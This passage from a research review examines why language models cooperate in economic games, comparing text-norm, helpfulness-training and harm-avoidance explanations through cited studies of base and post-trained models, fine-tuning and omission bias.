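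The original direction probably does not represent cooperativeness in general. In the stag hunt, two players earn 4 points each by hunting a stag together, while a player who hunts hare does not need a partner. Pushing Llama-3-8B in the "cooperative" direction made it favor hare. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos reasonably take the direction's effect in a second game as evidence that it is more than a marker for the word "Defect", but a learned ideal of working together should have made the model favor stag.

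They also claim that the final readings rank the models in the same order as their behavior after step-by-step reasoning, but the table contradicts this. Llama-3-70B has the highest reading, 0.821, yet its distance of 0.00 means that it always, or almost always, defected. When the researchers discuss the readings, they call that 0.00 full cooperation, but full cooperation is 2 on their scale, and elsewhere they correctly describe the same result as close to equilibrium. The readings also don't match Llama-3-8B's behavior. When the prompt no longer named the game, the model's cooperation rose from 2 to 100 percent in the runs that always took the most probable answer, but its internal profile hardly changed.

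A likely reason is that the readings were taken at a point where the model was not about to name an action. The prompts called for reasoning first and left out the usual chat markers, and Llama-3-8B's most probable continuation was "Please respond with your answer." The ratio between the probabilities of two unlikely words can be large but have little to do with the eventual choice. Shapira and colleagues use the same kind of ratio to predict human decisions, but they exclude any model that gives the decision words less than 80 percent of the probability on average.

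### One base model

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also applied the logit lens to the base version of Llama-3-8B and found the cooperative override there too. P(Cooperate) passed 0.60 by layer 13, peaked near 0.99 at layers 27 and 28, and stayed high to the end. It fell in the final layer only in the post-trained version. If assistant training had created the override, the base model should have had a weaker one or none. They conclude that pretraining created the tendency to cooperate and that later training suppressed it.

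This is their study's most direct evidence for the text-norm explanation, and it also counts against attributing all prosociality to helpfulness training. But it comes from one base model and a reading of two words, not from choices in a game. The problem of improbable words may be worse here because base models follow instructions poorly. Shapira and colleagues found that the probability on decision words fell from about 90 percent to below 10 percent when they gave base models prompts without a structured answer to complete.

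The base-model reading also comes from an earlier version of the experiment, before the researchers fixed the random prompts. In that version, the post-trained Llama-3-8B peaked at about 0.80, compared with 0.952 on the fixed prompts. The final reading for Llama-3-70B rose from 0.452 to 0.821 after the researchers replaced its prompts and corrected the calculation. The gap between 0.99 and 0.393 is larger than either change, so the base model may well lean further toward cooperation, but the size of the difference is unreliable.

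The order of the options may also influence the result. The prisoner's dilemma prompt lists Cooperate before Defect, and in the games with neutral labels the shape of the layer-by-layer curve depended on which label came first. Reversing the order in the base model would show how much of the 0.99 comes from position. Replacing the labels would be more informative, because Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report the effect of Circle and Square only for post-trained models and so have not shown that the words Cooperate and Defect produce the leaning in the base model. Liu and colleagues' comparison of seven model families, covered under "Training to be a helpful assistant", measures cooperation rates before and after post-training and does not depend on the logit lens.

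### Whether base models describe people or idealize them

Shapira and colleagues found that base models predict people's decisions in games with several rounds better than post-trained models do, which is evidence against the view that pretraining mainly teaches ideals. They compared 120 base models with post-trained models from the same developers on 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and two repeated matrix games, one of them the prisoner's dilemma. The base model's probabilities correlated more closely with the human choices in 213 of 235 comparisons. The researchers infer that base models reflect actual behavior fairly accurately and that post-training shifts models toward idealized behavior.

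This is a serious objection to the claim that models learn idealized behavior from text. But a correlation measures whether predictions rise and fall with human choices, not whether they are right on average. Suppose people cooperate 20, 40 and 60 percent of the time in three situations, and a model predicts 50, 70 and 90 percent. The correlation is perfect, although the model overestimates cooperation by 30 points each time. A base model could therefore correctly predict when people retaliate and still overestimate cooperation overall. Comparing average predicted and actual cooperation rates would be a better test of the claim than correlations are.

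In one-shot games, by contrast, post-trained models predicted people better in 57 of 71 comparisons, and their predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium. Shapira and colleagues count this as a shift toward norms too, but here the norm is the game-theoretic solution, which in a prisoner's dilemma is to defect. Post-training that moves a model toward that answer would make it less generous, much as the final layer of the post-trained Llama-3-8B moved the reading back toward Defect. Instruction tuning does not push all models toward social norms either, since Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) found in *Whose Norms?* that it made some model families follow local etiquette more and others less.

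### Training on different accounts of people

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) varied the training text to test whether it causes a model's behavior, which comparing finished models cannot show. They started from 1,625 scenarios in which people use AI assistants, and had a separate model write news articles, research papers, policy briefs and forum threads about them. Each document had four matched versions that differed in the users' main motive: helping others, exploiting others, advancing their own legitimate interests, or just completing the task. Each version formed a set of 12,358 training documents. The researchers trained separate copies of Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct on each set, three times per set with different random seeds.

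The trained models then played the sender in a trust game, starting with 10 dollars. OLMo sent an unfamiliar person an average of 3.4 dollars after training on documents about helpful users and 1.1 dollars after training on documents about exploitative ones. The original model sent 2.3 dollars, so the two kinds of text moved it in opposite directions. Qwen also sent more after the documents about helpful users than after those about exploitative ones, but both trained versions sent more than the original. Some of the change in Qwen therefore came from the additional training itself or from something the two sets of documents have in common.

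The documents were about users of AI systems, but the effect extended to people in general and to behavior in a simulation with a shared resource. When one Qwen model trained on antisocial documents joined four ordinary agents, none of the 15 groups preserved the resource for 12 months. When the added model was trained on prosocial documents instead, 14 of the 15 groups did.

Senders in a trust game may send money because they expect repayment, and Qwen's results fit that explanation. After a record of exploitative behavior, the antisocial version sent 0.08 dollars when a person decided how much to return, but 7.19 dollars when a random device decided. The other player still received whatever the device did not return, so the model was not simply unwilling to let that person have the money. OLMo's results fit less well, because its antisocial version sent less than its prosocial version despite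 expecting slightly more back from a full transfer (13.2 against 12.6 dollars).

In a dictator game where the gift was tripled but could not be repaid, prosocially trained Qwen models gave more to an AI user on average, but the amounts given by the antisocial models varied considerably between the three training runs. The documents' effect on generosity is therefore less certain than their effect on trust.

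Kumar and colleagues gave the documents, all on a single subject, to models that had already gone through assistant training, so their experiment does not show that ordinary pretraining makes models generous. It does show that descriptions of people can change how a model treats them, which the text-norm explanation requires. However, the documents present helpfulness or exploitation as what users commonly do, whereas the explanation depends on text about what people ought to do. Documents that described exploitation as common but wrong would help show which kind of text affects the model. The model should become less trusting if it learns from descriptions of behavior, but no less generous if it learns from ideals.

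## Training to be a helpful assistant

In assistant training, a good answer nearly always gives the user what they asked for. According to the helpfulness explanation, models extend this habit of serving the user to the other players in a game.

This account is incomplete because an assistant gives up nothing when it helps a user, but it gives up points when it contributes in a social dilemma. A game prompt also often involves two parties the model could help. It could be generous to the other player, or it could try to win as many points as possible because the user who wrote the prompt asked it to.

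Shapira and colleagues use a standard formula to describe how preference training changes a model. Developers reward answers that score well and penalize the model for moving far from its starting point. The ideal result of that trade-off is

p_new(x) ∝ p_old(x) × exp(r(x) / β),

where p_old(x) is the starting model's probability of giving answer x, r(x) is the answer's score, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model shares 40 percent of the time, sharing scores one unit higher than keeping, and β is 1. The odds of sharing rise from 0.67 to 0.67 × 2.72 = 1.81, a probability of 64 percent. With β at 0.5, the probability would be 83 percent. A modest preference among raters can therefore change a model a great deal. But raters mostly judge answers to ordinary requests, and the formula does not say how a preference learned from those requests carries over to a public goods game.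 Shapira and colleagues assume that raters favor cooperative and fair answers, and did not measure whether they do.

Learning to respond to people may also change how well a model tracks what they think. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) tested post-training as a "cooperative pressure" and found that post-trained models did better than base models on false-belief tasks, which involve predicting what someone with outdated information will think. Knowing what another player believes is different from wanting that player to do well, so this result supports only a small part of the explanation.

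If helpfulness training causes prosocial choices, post-trained models should make prosocial choices more often than their base models. An increase alone would be weak evidence, because post-training also teaches politeness, answer formats and often mathematics. The evidence would be stronger if the increase were larger in models trained on more examples of serving people, and if it depended, as described earlier, on who benefits.

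### Seven model families before and after training

Liu and colleagues tested the first prediction most directly. They compared seven families of small open-weight models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) at three stages: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and an "aligned" model after further training on preferences or rewards. Training ends with direct preference optimization for OLMo 3, SmolLM2, Zephyr and Tülu 3, with reinforcement learning from human feedback for InternLM2 and Nemotron-Cascade, and with another kind of reinforcement learning for DeepSeekMath, a mathematics model.

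The models played seven games with 84 combinations of payoffs and group sizes. Three of the games were public goods, trust and the traveler's dilemma. In the donation game, each of three players can pay to benefit the other two. In another game, players share a resource that yields less per unit the more they take in total. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone benefits if at least one player pays. In the assurance game, players can either take a safe payment or join a project, which is profitable only if enough others join.

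Copies of the same model played together for 200 rounds and saw either the last two rounds or the last forty. The prompt gave a 99 percent chance of another round and set long-run points as the goal. The models wrote a rationale before choosing. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices when the models saw forty rounds, first at the payoffs most favorable to cooperation and then at the least favorable.

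| Game | Base | Fine-tuned | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 59.8 → 57.2 | 43.2 → 33.7 | 42.2 → 31.4 |
| Shared resource | 68.0 → 65.6 | 31.4 → 27.1 | 23.6 → 19.5 |
| Donation | 54.3 → 54.3 | 15.9 → 13.4 | 11.7 → 8.7 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 80.6 → 70.2 | 51.9 → 42.3 | 46.0 → 33.8 |
| Assurance | 87.2 → 87.3 | 80.8 → 75.0 | 85.2 → 76.4 |

Cooperation fell after post-training, and most of the fall came with supervised fine-tuning. Across the 68 payoff settings of these five games and the trust game, the average fine-tuned model cooperated less than the average base model in 66, and the average aligned model did so in 64. The ordering was the same in the trust game alone. The traveler's dilemma was the only game in which post-training moved models toward the generous choice, naming a high price. On a scale from 0 to 100, base models named prices of about 40 on average, fine-tuned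 models about 67 and aligned models about 62.

These results contradict the simplest version of the helpfulness explanation, in which assistant training makes models more generous in any dilemma. They are easier to reconcile with a version in which the model serves the user, since the prompt asked for points. However, the post-trained models weren't pursuing points very well. In the donation game, a player pays c to give b to each of two others. If everyone stops giving after a single defection, the condition for cooperation to pay in the long run becomes

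δ ≥ c / 2b,

where δ is the chance of another round. In the least favorable setting, the total benefit 2b is 1.1 times the cost, so the threshold is 1 / 1.1, or about 0.91. The models were told 0.99. A self-interested player with such partners would therefore cooperate in every donation setting, but the aligned models did so only about 10 percent of the time and earned less than the base models as a result.

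Liu and colleagues found that cooperation fell by 8.1 points in fine-tuned models and 10.9 points in aligned models when the visible history grew from two rounds to forty, compared with 1.2 points in base models. They call this drop the memory curse, and suggest that the models stop cooperating after a partner defects and then fail to resume. Most of the gap between base models and the later stages would probably remain with a two-round history, because fine-tuned models cooperated about 27 points less than base models, and aligned models about 30 points less, averaged over the five games in the table.

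The donation game also provides a limited test of whether models care how much others gain, because Liu and colleagues varied the benefit to others without changing the giver's cost. When the total benefit rose from 1.1 to 2.4 times the cost, giving rose from 13.4 to 15.9 percent in fine-tuned models and from 8.7 to 11.7 percent in aligned ones, but did not change in base models. The helpfulness explanation predicts such an increase, but the effect is small, and a larger benefit also gives a self-interested player more reason to sustain cooperation in a repeated game.

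### What the base models were doing

The fall in cooperation is meaningful only if the base models were choosing to cooperate in the first place. Their average rates hardly respond to payoffs in most of the games, and the averages conceal very different models. These are the contribution rates in the public goods game at the highest return (a marginal per-capita return of 0.8), with forty visible rounds:

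| Model family | Base | Fine-tuned | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 99.8% | 40.7% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeekMath | 98.6% | 35.6% | 3.8% |
| Tülu 3 (base: Llama 3.1) | 98.5% | 50.6% | 45.4% |
| Zephyr (base: Mistral) | 47.9% | 56.8% | 90.6% |
| InternLM2 | 36.9% | 46.4% | 54.4% |
| OLMo 3 | 20.3% | 8.5% | 16.1% |
| Nemotron-Cascade (base: Qwen3) | 16.8% | 63.9% | 50.7% |

The average fell only because of the first three families, whose base models contributed almost every time at every payoff. In the other four, the average contribution rose from about 30 percent in the base models to 44 percent after fine-tuning and 53 percent after alignment.

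Leaving out the families with the highest starting rates makes a rise more likely, so these numbers do not establish that post-training increases contributions. The same four families still become less cooperative in the other two games, falling from 23 to 19 to 16 percent in the donation game and from 47 to 31 to 29 percent in the shared resource game. The overall fall in public goods is also uncertain. The average fall from base to fine-tuned models is about 20 points, but families differ so much that the 95 percent interval runs from a fall of about 58 points to a rise of about 17.

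SmolLM2's base model is the clearest case of cooperation without any apparent preference for it. In all five games in the first table, it chose the cooperative option at least 99 percent of the time, whatever the payoffs. But in the traveler's dilemma, where low prices are the least cooperative choice, it named prices of about 4 out of 100. A model that had learned an ideal of mutual benefit should have named high prices. If the cooperative option and the lowest price were both listed first, a simpler possibility is that the model tends to pick the first option. Liu and colleagues don't describe varying the order.

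InternLM2's base model seems to have chosen almost at random, with a slight bias against cooperating. It cooperated between 35 and 46 percent of the time in all five games at every payoff, even in the assurance game, where joining can be the most profitable choice. After post-training, it distinguished between the games better. It joined the assurance project about 80 percent of the time, while its giving in the donation game fell to about 35 percent.

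Two base models, Qwen3 and OLMo 3, did behave differently across games. They donated at most about 2 percent of the time when giving was costly, but joined the assurance project at least 89 percent of the time. In the volunteer's dilemma, OLMo 3's rate of volunteering fell from 83 to 30 percent as the cost of volunteering rose.

This weakens both the text-norm and the helpfulness explanations. If a base model cooperates regardless of payoffs, its cooperation is little evidence that pretraining taught it to be fair, and losing that cooperation is little evidence that post-training made it selfish. Llama 3.1's base model leaned heavily toward cooperation here, as Llama-3-8B's did in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's internal readings. But the Llama 3.1 base model also named low prices in the traveler's dilemma, about 27 out of 100, so it may have been responding to how the options were presented rather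 than to their consequences.

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version has other problems too. Post-training covers many different treatments. DeepSeekMath's public goods contributions fell from 98.6 to 3.8 percent after post-training, but this is not evidence against helpfulness training if that training focused mainly on mathematics. The three stages of a model family also may not form an exact sequence, since SmolLM2's fine-tuned model came from a slightly different base model than the one Liu and colleagues tested.

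### Single decisions and successive stages

Single decisions measure a model's generosity toward a stranger better than repeated play, where one early defection can ruin cooperation for many rounds. In the one-shot public goods game, aligned models contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than fine-tuned ones, but in repeated play they contributed 0.8 percentage points less often.

The one-shot increase is some evidence that preference training encourages giving, but aligned models gave 1.7 percentage points less often in the donation game. In the remaining games with two options, the difference ranged from −3.9 points in trust to +3.5 in the shared resource game, and it varied far more between model families than these averages suggest. In a separate public goods test, Liu and colleagues told models that the current round was the last and hid the earlier rounds. Fine-tuned models contributed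 about 51 percent of the time, and aligned models about 47 percent. Many of these models will evidently contribute even with no future rounds to gain from, but preference training did not make them do so more often in this test.

Liu and colleagues report one-shot rates at all three stages only for Nemotron-Cascade, which they also followed through four later stages of training. The table shows the model's average cooperation in the same five games, with a slightly different set of payoffs.

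| Training completed | What the training teaches or rewards | One decision | Repeated, 40 visible rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (Qwen3) | predicting text | 55.4% | 46.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | example dialogue, reasoning and code | 39.9% | 45.5% |
| Human feedback | answers that people prefer | 55.9% | 38.6% |
| Instruction following | keeping to explicit constraints | 67.1% | 53.1% |
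| Mathematics | correct answers | 65.8% | 54.2% |
| Coding | programs that pass tests | 61.4% | 53.4% |
| Software repair | repairs close to a reference | 62.4% | 52.0% |

In single decisions, the two stages closest to helpfulness training raised cooperation the most. Training on human feedback raised it by 16 points and training to follow instructions by another 11, while none of the three technical stages changed it by more than about 4. This is the best evidence in Liu and colleagues' data for the helpfulness explanation, because it links the rise to a specific kind of training and not just to post-training in general.

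This evidence still comes from only one model family, and much of it doesn't fit the explanation. Supervised fine-tuning also teaches a model to help, yet it reduced one-shot cooperation by more than 15 points, so human feedback only brought cooperation back to where it had started. In repeated play, human feedback lowered cooperation by about 7 points. The stage with the highest one-shot rate taught the model to obey constraints on its answers, such as a required format, which does not involve benefiting a third party. If the model cooperated in order to benefit others, its cooperation should still depend on how much they benefit, but this stage nearly eliminated its response to payoffs in repeated play, where the fall in cooperation from the most to the least favorable payoffs shrank from 12.6 points to 0.8.

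Each stage also builds on the earlier ones, and *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* warns against interpreting such comparisons as the effect of a single stage. Human feedback might have had a different effect if it had come before fine-tuning on code and reasoning, or after training on mathematics. To measure the effect of helpfulness data, researchers would have to train copies of the same base model on different amounts of it and keep all other training the same.

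### Predicting people instead of playing

Liu and colleagues measured what models choose, whereas Shapira and colleagues, whose study is described earlier, measured how well models predict people's choices. They found that base models predicted better in games with several rounds and post-trained models in one-shot games.

Base models predicted better than assistants in every kind of longer game. They won 75 comparisons to 4 in bargaining, 32 to 4 in persuasion, 25 to 1 in negotiation, and 81 to 13 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game. They also won by about five to one when both models in a pair received the same prompt format, so the formatting usually used with assistants does not explain the assistants' poorer predictions.

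As in one-shot games, post-trained models did better in the first round of the longer games, before there was any history. In bargaining, for example, they won 61 to 32 on first-round decisions, but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on. Shapira and colleagues infer that post-training makes models worse at predicting retaliation, bluffing and other responses to what has happened so far. The first-round results make it unlikely that post-training simply erased information about how people behave.

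This does not show that post-training makes models generous. A model may expect people to defect and still cooperate itself, while a model that always played the equilibrium would predict people poorly because people often don't play it. The two kinds of evidence even seem to conflict. If post-training had made models less inclined to retaliate, a longer record of past defections should have reduced post-trained models' cooperation less, but in Liu and colleagues' games it reduced their cooperation more.

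In the one-shot games, post-trained models' predictions also correlated more strongly with the Nash equilibrium than base models' did (0.41 against 0.28 on average). People's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the equilibrium, so moving toward it improved the predictions. Post-trained models beat base models 57 to 14 even in games with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, where the equilibrium is mutual defection, which is worse for both players than cooperating. It is hard to see why training models to expect kindness would have this effect, although, as noted earlier, a model that expects too much cooperation in every game can still have a high correlation.

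Shapira and colleagues suggest that the change may come from raters who prefer fair and cooperative answers. They also suggest that post-training may reinforce textbook answers, since one-shot games are common in textbooks. In that case, the one-shot result would reflect recall and correctness and have little to do with helpfulness.

### Training the tendency directly

Very little training can change how much a model cooperates. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) first tested GPT-4o in 50 sessions of three games and compared it with 112 people from an earlier experiment by van Leeuwen and Alger. One game was a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. If the first player cooperates, the second earns fewer points by cooperating than by defecting, and the game then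 ends, so there is no later round in which cooperation could be repaid.

GPT-4o made this sacrifice 98 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for people. Its rate also depended less on the size of the sacrifice, staying between 90 and 100 percent across six sets of payoffs, while people's ranged from 15 to 50 percent. The model predicted that others would return cooperation only 67 percent of the time.

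To summarize these choices, Lu and colleagues fitted a utility function that subtracts a penalty for earning less than the other player (envy) and another for earning more (guilt). The guilt weight was 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for people. When a player who is ahead gives one point to the other, the gap narrows by two, so guilt falls by twice this weight. Ignoring the function's small moral term, that reduction is worth 1.22 points to GPT-4o, more than the point it gives up, and 0.48 to people. By this measure, GPT-4o would rather give points away than stay ahead. Lu and colleagues caution that the numbers describe its choices and don't measure any preference inside the model.

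They then fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o on 400 solved examples each, all of them prisoner's dilemmas of this kind with different payoffs. One version learned to maximize its own expected points. The other learned a moral rule that gives equal weight to its own expected points and to the points it would get if the other player acted as it does:

u = ½ × (own points, given what the other is likely to do) + ½ × (own points, if the other follows the same strategy).

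| Choice | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates after the other has cooperated | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Cooperates when moving first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Returns money in the trust game | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Offers an equal split in the ultimatum game | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

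The strongest result is in the first row, where training on 400 examples removed a sacrifice that GPT-4o had made almost every time. The moral version still made it in most cases but responded more to the payoffs. When mutual cooperation gave each player 45 points and one-sided defection gave the defector 90 and the cooperator 10, the moral version returned cooperation only 32 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for GPT-4o. If the first player always cooperated and the second always defected, each would average (90 + 10) / 2 = 50 points, since each is equally likely to move first. That is more than the 45 from mutual cooperation, so the lower rate is consistent with the moral rule, even though the rule usually favors cooperation.

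The self-interested version was less consistent. It always cooperated when moving first, although its own predictions about the other player made this a poor choice. In the game just described, it predicted a 50 percent chance that the other player would cooperate if it cooperated, and a 47 percent chance if it defected. Cooperating would then earn 0.5 × 45 + 0.5 × 10 = 27.5 points on average, and defecting 0.47 × 90 + 0.53 × 15 = 50.3. Lu and colleagues suspect that their choice of examples caused this, since cooperation was the best first move in many of them.

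Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o also put others ahead of itself when asked whom a self-driving car should protect. Lu and colleagues suggest that general training for helpfulness and harmlessness may be responsible. They did not test this, and other results in the same study show that it can't be the full explanation. Two other OpenAI models, o3-mini and o4-mini, were also trained as assistants, but they hardly ever cooperated in the three games except by accepting ultimatum offers.

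The fine-tuning shows that a tendency to cooperate can depend on a small amount of training, so it would not be surprising if GPT-4o's cooperation came from a small part of its original post-training. But Lu and colleagues trained their models on answers to a particular game and saw the clearest change in that same game. The helpfulness explanation requires much broader transfer, from answering users' requests to making sacrifices for other players.

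The other two games show how limited transfer can be. The self-interested version still returned money in the trust game 55 percent of the time, although keeping it always paid more. In the most unequal ultimatum game, it always refused an offer of 15 points, even though refusing left it with only 10. Training on 400 examples of self-interest did not reliably make the model self-interested in a related game, so training to serve users may not make it generous to strangers. However, assistants receive far more training, and of more varied kinds, which may transfer better.

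## Politeness, refusal and the avoidance of harmful-sounding choices

According to the avoidance explanation, a model plays generously because the selfish option sounds rude or harmful. A model trained to be polite and to refuse dangerous requests might also prefer the default or lean toward answering "no". These habits would affect its choices even when nothing in the prompt sounds harmful. They are easy to check for, because the choice should flip when the selfish outcome becomes the default or when "yes" and "no" swap meanings.

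### How declining can look like generosity

Suppose neighbors share a repair fund and one of them has 20 dollars. In one version of the question, the money will go into the fund by default, and the model must say whether to withdraw it. In the other, the neighbor will keep the money by default, and the model must say whether to pay it in. The possible outcomes are the same. A model that favors contributing to the fund answers "no" to withdrawing the money and "yes" to paying it in, while a model that merely declines answers "no" both times.

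| Withdraw it? | Pay it in? | What the answers suggest | Example share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | a consistent preference for giving | 30% |
| Yes | No | a consistent preference for keeping | 20% |
| No | No | leaving things as they are | 45% |
| Yes | Yes | changing things either way | 5% |

From the shares in the last column, the model gives 30 + 45 = 75 percent of the time in the first version and 30 + 5 = 35 percent in the second. The 40-point gap is the share of double "no" answers minus the share of double "yes" answers. A researcher would report a generous model after using only the first version and a fairly selfish one after using only the second.

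In both of these questions, answering "no" means doing nothing, so a "no" could reflect either reluctance to act or a preference for the word itself. Adding the question "Will you leave the money in the fund?" would separate these explanations, because doing nothing would then require a "yes".

In many laboratory games, however, doing nothing is the selfish choice. Players in public goods and dictator games start with the money, so a model that prefers inaction should give less than it otherwise would. This preference can increase generosity only if the prompt makes giving the default or requires the model to act in order to take money, as in the dictator game with a taking option covered under "Tests borrowed from experiments on people". In the prisoner's dilemma, usually neither option is the default, so any avoidance of defection would have to come from the prompt's wording.

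### Moral advice from four assistants

Most of the evidence on these habits comes from studies of moral advice rather than games. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked models either to advise people facing realistic dilemmas or to answer as a person would. They first compared the models with 285 people from a representative US sample on 22 dilemmas. Dolan lists the models as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, all now several generations old.

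Nine of the dilemmas were collective action problems, such as whether to save water during a drought, which set self-interest against the greater good. The other 13, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, set the overall benefit of an act against a moral rule. The models answered the collective action problems more altruistically than people did. In the moral dilemmas they usually recommended doing nothing, a preference psychologists call omission bias, and they did so more often than people.

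Study 2, with 474 participants, presented the moral dilemmas in logically equivalent versions. The models again preferred inaction. Most also leaned toward answering "no", which people did not, so rewording a question could reverse the models' advice. Study 3, with 491 new participants and everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, found the same two biases in the models. The researchers preregistered both studies. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people's answers to the Reddit dilemmas differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the "yes" and "no" wordings, while the four models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

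The lean toward "no" depends on the questions as well as the model. According to the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, GPT-4o was the only model without this lean in Study 2. On the Reddit dilemmas, however, all four models tested, including GPT-4o, had a gap at least twice the human one.

Altruistic advice is also weaker evidence of generosity than an altruistic choice in a game. A model that recommends saving water gives up nothing, not even the points it could lose in a game.

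### Whether the altruism survives a swap

If avoidance explains the models' altruistic answers, those answers should be less common when altruism requires action, and they were. 404 Media reports that, in questions about helping others, the models chose the altruistic option 99.25 percent of the time when it required doing nothing and about half the time when it required action. People chose it about half the time in both cases, so the models were more altruistic than people only when altruism required no action.

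It would be a mistake to conclude that a preference for inaction accounts for all of the extra altruism. A model as altruistic as people but more reluctant to act should have fallen below 50 percent when altruism required action, and these models did not. Suppose that a is the rate of altruistic answers without any preference for inaction, and that the preference adds k points in one version and subtracts k in the other. Then

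a + k = 99 and a − k = 50,

which makes a about 75 and k about 25. On this estimate, the models were still some 25 points more altruistic than people once the two versions are balanced. The estimate is rough, because "about half" is not an exact figure, the average may hide large differences between the four models, and a rate close to 100 percent leaves no room for either tendency to show its full size.

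404 Media's example of the swap is confusing. It contrasts "Do you quit?" with "Do you stay?" for someone in a hated job that helps many people, but staying is the altruistic option and requires no action in either case. A proper swap would ask someone else whether to take such a job. Taken literally, the example would also mean that models gave more altruistic answers when these required a "yes", the opposite of the bias that Cheung and colleagues found. The reported rates more likely come from dilemmas that changed which option required action.

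### Where the biases come from

In Study 4, Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning. According to Dolan, these were three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, a version fine-tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, which was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The chatbot strongly preferred inaction and answering "no", while the base model and Centaur did not. Centaur was also fine-tuned, so the result points to chatbot training in particular, which Cheung and colleagues conclude is probably the source of both biases.

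Neither the paper's abstract nor Dolan's account reports a Study 4 result for altruism, so the suggestion that fine-tuning also made the models altruistic is a hypothesis. Study 4 supports it only to the extent that altruistic answers come from a preference for inaction. By the estimate above, that preference explains about half of the gap between models and people when altruism means doing nothing, and none of the altruism that remains after balancing the two versions.

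The comparison covers only one model family, and a base model that answers almost at random would also show neither bias. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) note that models could differ in bias because of pretraining, fine-tuning or chance variation in training. They trace the biases to pretraining and find that fine-tuning modifies them. Their work concerns cognitive biases in general, so it does not refute Study 4, but it is a reason to repeat the comparison in more families, with several training runs for each.

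### How common the preference for inaction is

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested the preference for inaction on many more questions than Cheung and colleagues did. They wrote each of 218 moral scenarios in two versions with opposite defaults. In one scenario, a driver has badly injured a deer and a friend can end its suffering. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's instruction to kill it. In the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver objects. Answering "no" both times leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second, so it cannot reflect a consistent view of what should happen to the deer.

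The table gives their results as percentages of scenarios. The last column, calculated from the first two, shows how many percentage points of support an outcome gains on average when it becomes the default.

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent | Gain from being the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1 | 5.0 | 45.9 | 44.1 |
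| GPT-4o mini | 45.0 | 2.3 | 52.8 | 42.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 29.8 | 4.6 | 65.6 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.4 | 8.4 | 64.2 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5 | 1.4 | 82.1 | 15.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0 | 4.6 | 84.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3 | 22.7 | 71.0 | −16.4 |

For three of the models, making an outcome the default raised support for it by more than 40 points. An effect of that size could easily make a model look generous in a study where the generous outcome is always the default. But the effect varied between models. In all three model families with two sizes, the larger model had a weaker preference for inaction, and Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned toward intervening.

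These rates would probably be lower for ordinary questions. Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which a model gave conflicting answers when it role-played five moral philosophers, because they expected difficult choices to encourage inaction. Double "no" answers averaged about 30 percent in the selected scenarios and about 17 percent in a random sample from the full pool. "No" also means inaction in every question, so the results cannot separate the two biases that Cheung and colleagues distinguished.

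Affonso's survey of games also includes GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4o mini, which declined more often in the moral scenarios, cooperated far more than Gemini 2.0 Flash, as the avoidance explanation would predict. But two models are too few to establish a connection, and Affonso labeled the choices with neutral letters, so the models had no harsh word to avoid.

Lee and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias. Asking models to state a moral principle before answering lowered the average rate of double "no" answers, but this overstates the improvement because double "yes" answers became more common. Asking models to give a tentative answer and then argue against it raised the rate of double "no" answers. The researchers suggest that a model may lean toward inaction when it is uncertain and then justify that first response.

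### Harsher words for the same payoffs

Researchers can test whether avoidance affects play in games by changing how the options sound while keeping the payoffs the same. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, did this in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. They told their main model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to be strategic and maximize its payoff, and had it play against four fixed strategies and a copy of itself. They ran each condition 30 times.

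The standard instructions called the options "Cooperate" and "Defect". A moralized version called them "cooperate fairly" and "exploit", and a third version described cooperation as safer but vulnerable and defection as riskier but potentially more rewarding. GPT-5.2 cooperated more with the moralized wording than with either alternative. When two copies played each other, they also earned more on average with the moralized wording.

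This result fits the avoidance explanation better than the advice studies do, because the wording changed a choice in a game and the model had an explicitly selfish goal. However, the moralized version both made the selfish option less attractive with "exploit" and made the cooperative one more attractive with "fairly." A model that had learned ideals of fairness from text would respond to "fairly." Ye and colleagues would have to test each word separately to learn which one mattered. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos replaced both action labels with Circle and Square, which has the same limitation because it removes a pleasant word and an unpleasant one together.

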